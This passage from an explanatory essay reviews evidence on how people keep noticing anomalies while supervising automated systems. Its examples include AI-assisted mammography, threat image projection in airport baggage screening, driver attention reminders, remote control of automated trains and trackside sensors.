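Even the gain may partly come from students who answered correctly without finding the cancer. The students reported only whether a cancer was present, not where it was, and their second look lasted about half a second. Kunar suspects that a mark in the wrong place persuaded them they had overlooked something.

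People who look without seeing the machine's result can find things it misses. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske et al., 2026) is a field study that followed 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result, and the software assessed it separately. Together, the radiologists and the software found 115 cancers. Both radiologists missed 10 of these, and the software missed 13, including four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type.

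The radiologists found 92 of the 102 cancers that the software flagged, or 90%. If they found the same share of the cancers it missed, both would have missed only one or two. The true number is probably higher, because German screening in earlier years detected only about 70% of cancers, though some of the rest will have grown after the scan. The extra detections also required more work, as cases needing a group discussion rose from 1,403 to 2,264 and women called back for tests from 689 to 838.

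This is good evidence that independent readers catch what software doesn't flag. It doesn't show that withholding the software's answer helped them do so, because no group of radiologists saw the answer first.

Drivers have no time to record a judgement before the car acts, but remote agents might. An agent could describe the scene before seeing the car's question, and someone who had just noted a school bus with flashing lights would probably be less likely to answer "No". No study described here has tested this. If describing the scene added ten seconds to a 30-second answer, a company would need a third more agents to handle the same number of questions.

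### Planted targets

Real threats are rare in passengers' bags, so airports use threat image projection, which inserts a recorded X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners learn at once whether they caught it, and the system keeps a score. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many airports follow an EU rule under which screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

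Laboratory research gives good reason to expect that more frequent targets would help. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people who rarely find a target search less and become less willing to report one. Hits and false alarms both fall. More frequent targets should reverse this, and *Why stop after 20 minutes?* found that target frequency did change screeners' willingness to report a threat in a simulated task. If greater willingness to report is the main effect, airports will detect more threats but also search more bags needlessly, which is a reasonable tradeoff when a search takes a few minutes.

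Real bombs are so rare that it is much harder to establish whether planted targets help screeners find them. Scores on planted targets are an imperfect substitute, because screeners could learn to spot flaws in the images instead of the weapons. Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted targets, but some looked fake. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a bomb passing through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying on a small purse.

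That danger seems small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 other screeners on the same images. They estimate that removing the most helpful flaw, an item lying at an odd angle to everything around it, would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

A more serious limit is that the library contains only the threats someone thought to include. Practice at finding guns and bombs may not help a screener notice other kinds of danger. It might even narrow the screener's search, as looking for nodules apparently did for the radiologists who missed the gorilla.

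A robotaxi company could slip recorded scenes with known answers into its agents' queue, since planting obstacles on a public road would be reckless. Some scenes could contain a hazard unrelated to the question, such as a child running behind a bus, so the company could measure how often its agents notice things they weren't asked about.

Real failures can also make supervisors more attentive for a while. In the Delft simulator, 10 of the 13 hands-off supervisors didn't respond to the tree, but only two failed to respond to the motorcycle a minute later.

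### Reminders to watch the road

Many cars that steer themselves monitor the driver with a camera or a sensor in the steering wheel, and warn drivers who stop paying attention. These warnings can bring a driver's eyes back to the road, but a camera can't detect whether the driver expects the car to brake, as most of the drivers who crashed in the Volvo experiment did.

The evidence for making drivers hold the wheel is mixed. In the Delft simulator, the rule cut failures to respond from 12 in 26 to 4 in 26, although drivers were distracted for about as long with it as without it. Cabrall and colleagues suggest that touching the wheel prepares a person to steer. They also concede that some participants may have been unsure which responses the simulator allowed, and holding the wheel could have removed that doubt. The entire reduction came from the first hazard. On Volvo's test track, the same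 rule made little difference.

Reminders could also depend on how much attention the road demands. Cabrall argues in *Human Factors of Monitoring Driving Automation* (2019) for judging a driver's vigilance against those demands, because driving doesn't always need full attention. This should make reminders less annoying. But if the software judges the demands using the same perception system the driver is supervising, it may miss a person in the road, class the road as empty, and let the driver look away.

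Gaze reminders have therefore been good for attention, without good evidence that they improve the detection of hazards the car has missed.

### Pictures and sound in the control room

A control room that displays only the objects software has detected hides the ones it missed. Unprocessed video and sound could reveal some of them. Cogan and Milius (2023), in *Remote control concept for automated trains as a fallback system*, built a workstation from which a person could drive an automated train after a fault. Thirteen students used it to drive a simulated train for nine kilometres, and their most frequent request was for audio, both warnings and sounds from the train's surroundings.

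Twenty-six people, including seven train drivers and 11 signallers, tried an improved version. They reported a low workload, and every group rated its own awareness of the situation above 70%. Neither trial measured whether anyone spotted an anomaly, so the evidence is limited to preference, workload and awareness.

The workstation would also have made anomalies that the system hadn't flagged hard to spot for much of a journey. While the train drove itself, the main screen showed a map of the area, and the operator saw the track only after the system reported a fault. Cogan and Milius chose this design partly because continuous supervision of one train would be inefficient.

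Continuous sound might solve part of the problem, since a bang can get the attention of someone who isn't watching a screen. But an operator responsible for 20 trains couldn't listen to all of them, and software that chose which sounds to pass on could miss the important one. Cogan and Milius also mention feedback through touch, which might convey vibration, but they didn't test it.

### Practice at the controls

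Bainbridge suggested letting operators control a plant by hand for part of each shift. Similarly, Cogan and Milius list daily test runs by human drivers among the safety measures of Nuremberg's driverless metro. These runs may keep a few drivers familiar with the line, and they give a person a chance to notice changes along it.

No study described here measures whether such practice preserves the ability to detect anomalies. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that it does, because its doctors' unaided detection apparently declined even though they regularly had days without AI.

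Ordinary practice also contains few anomalies. A driver on test runs practises braking and learns the route, but may go months without finding anything wrong. A simulator can supply as many anomalies as the trainer wants but, like the airport's library, it contains only those that someone has imagined. Both kinds of practice take staff time, and manual runs give up some of the automation's benefits.

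### Sensors in place of senses

Railways can instead find other ways to detect what the driver used to see, hear, feel and smell. Nuremberg's trains carry detectors for fire, obstructions and derailment, and fences help keep the track clear. Staff in the signal box respond to emergency messages from passengers, who can therefore still report smoke, but a driverless freight train has nobody on board to do this.

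| What a driver might notice | Possible replacement | What it can cover | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smell of an overheated brake | Temperature sensors on the train or beside the track | Heat in the parts they measure | Other parts, and faults that begin after the train passes a trackside sensor |
| A bang under the floor | Microphone or obstruction detector | Impacts strong enough to register | What the train hit, unless another sensor identifies it |
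| A jolt | Accelerometer or derailment detector | Rough track or a derailed wheel | The cause of the rough track |
| A fallen fence | Camera and stored images of the route | Visible changes at recorded places | Which changes are dangerous |
| A person behaving oddly near the line | Camera and software that tracks people | Position and movement | What the person knows or intends |

Software can also look for any abnormal reading from these sensors, which may reveal a fault that nobody listed in advance. This still requires a sensor that responds to the fault and someone to work out what the reading means.

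More sensors also mean more false alarms. If each train had ten detectors and each detector gave one false alarm a month, a fleet of 50 trains would produce 500 a month, or about 17 a day, and somebody would have to check them. Sensors can improve detection of the particular faults they measure, but no study described here compares them with an attentive driver at noticing unexpected anomalies.

Breast screening provides figures for partial replacement, although the software there replaced a reader's judgement rather than a sense. Lehnen and colleagues calculated that one radiologist and the software, working separately, would have found about 110 of the 115 cancers between them. The software alone flagged 102, and two radiologists without it found 105. The improvement over two radiologists could be chance, but the improvement over the software alone is a reason to keep at least one person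 looking independently.
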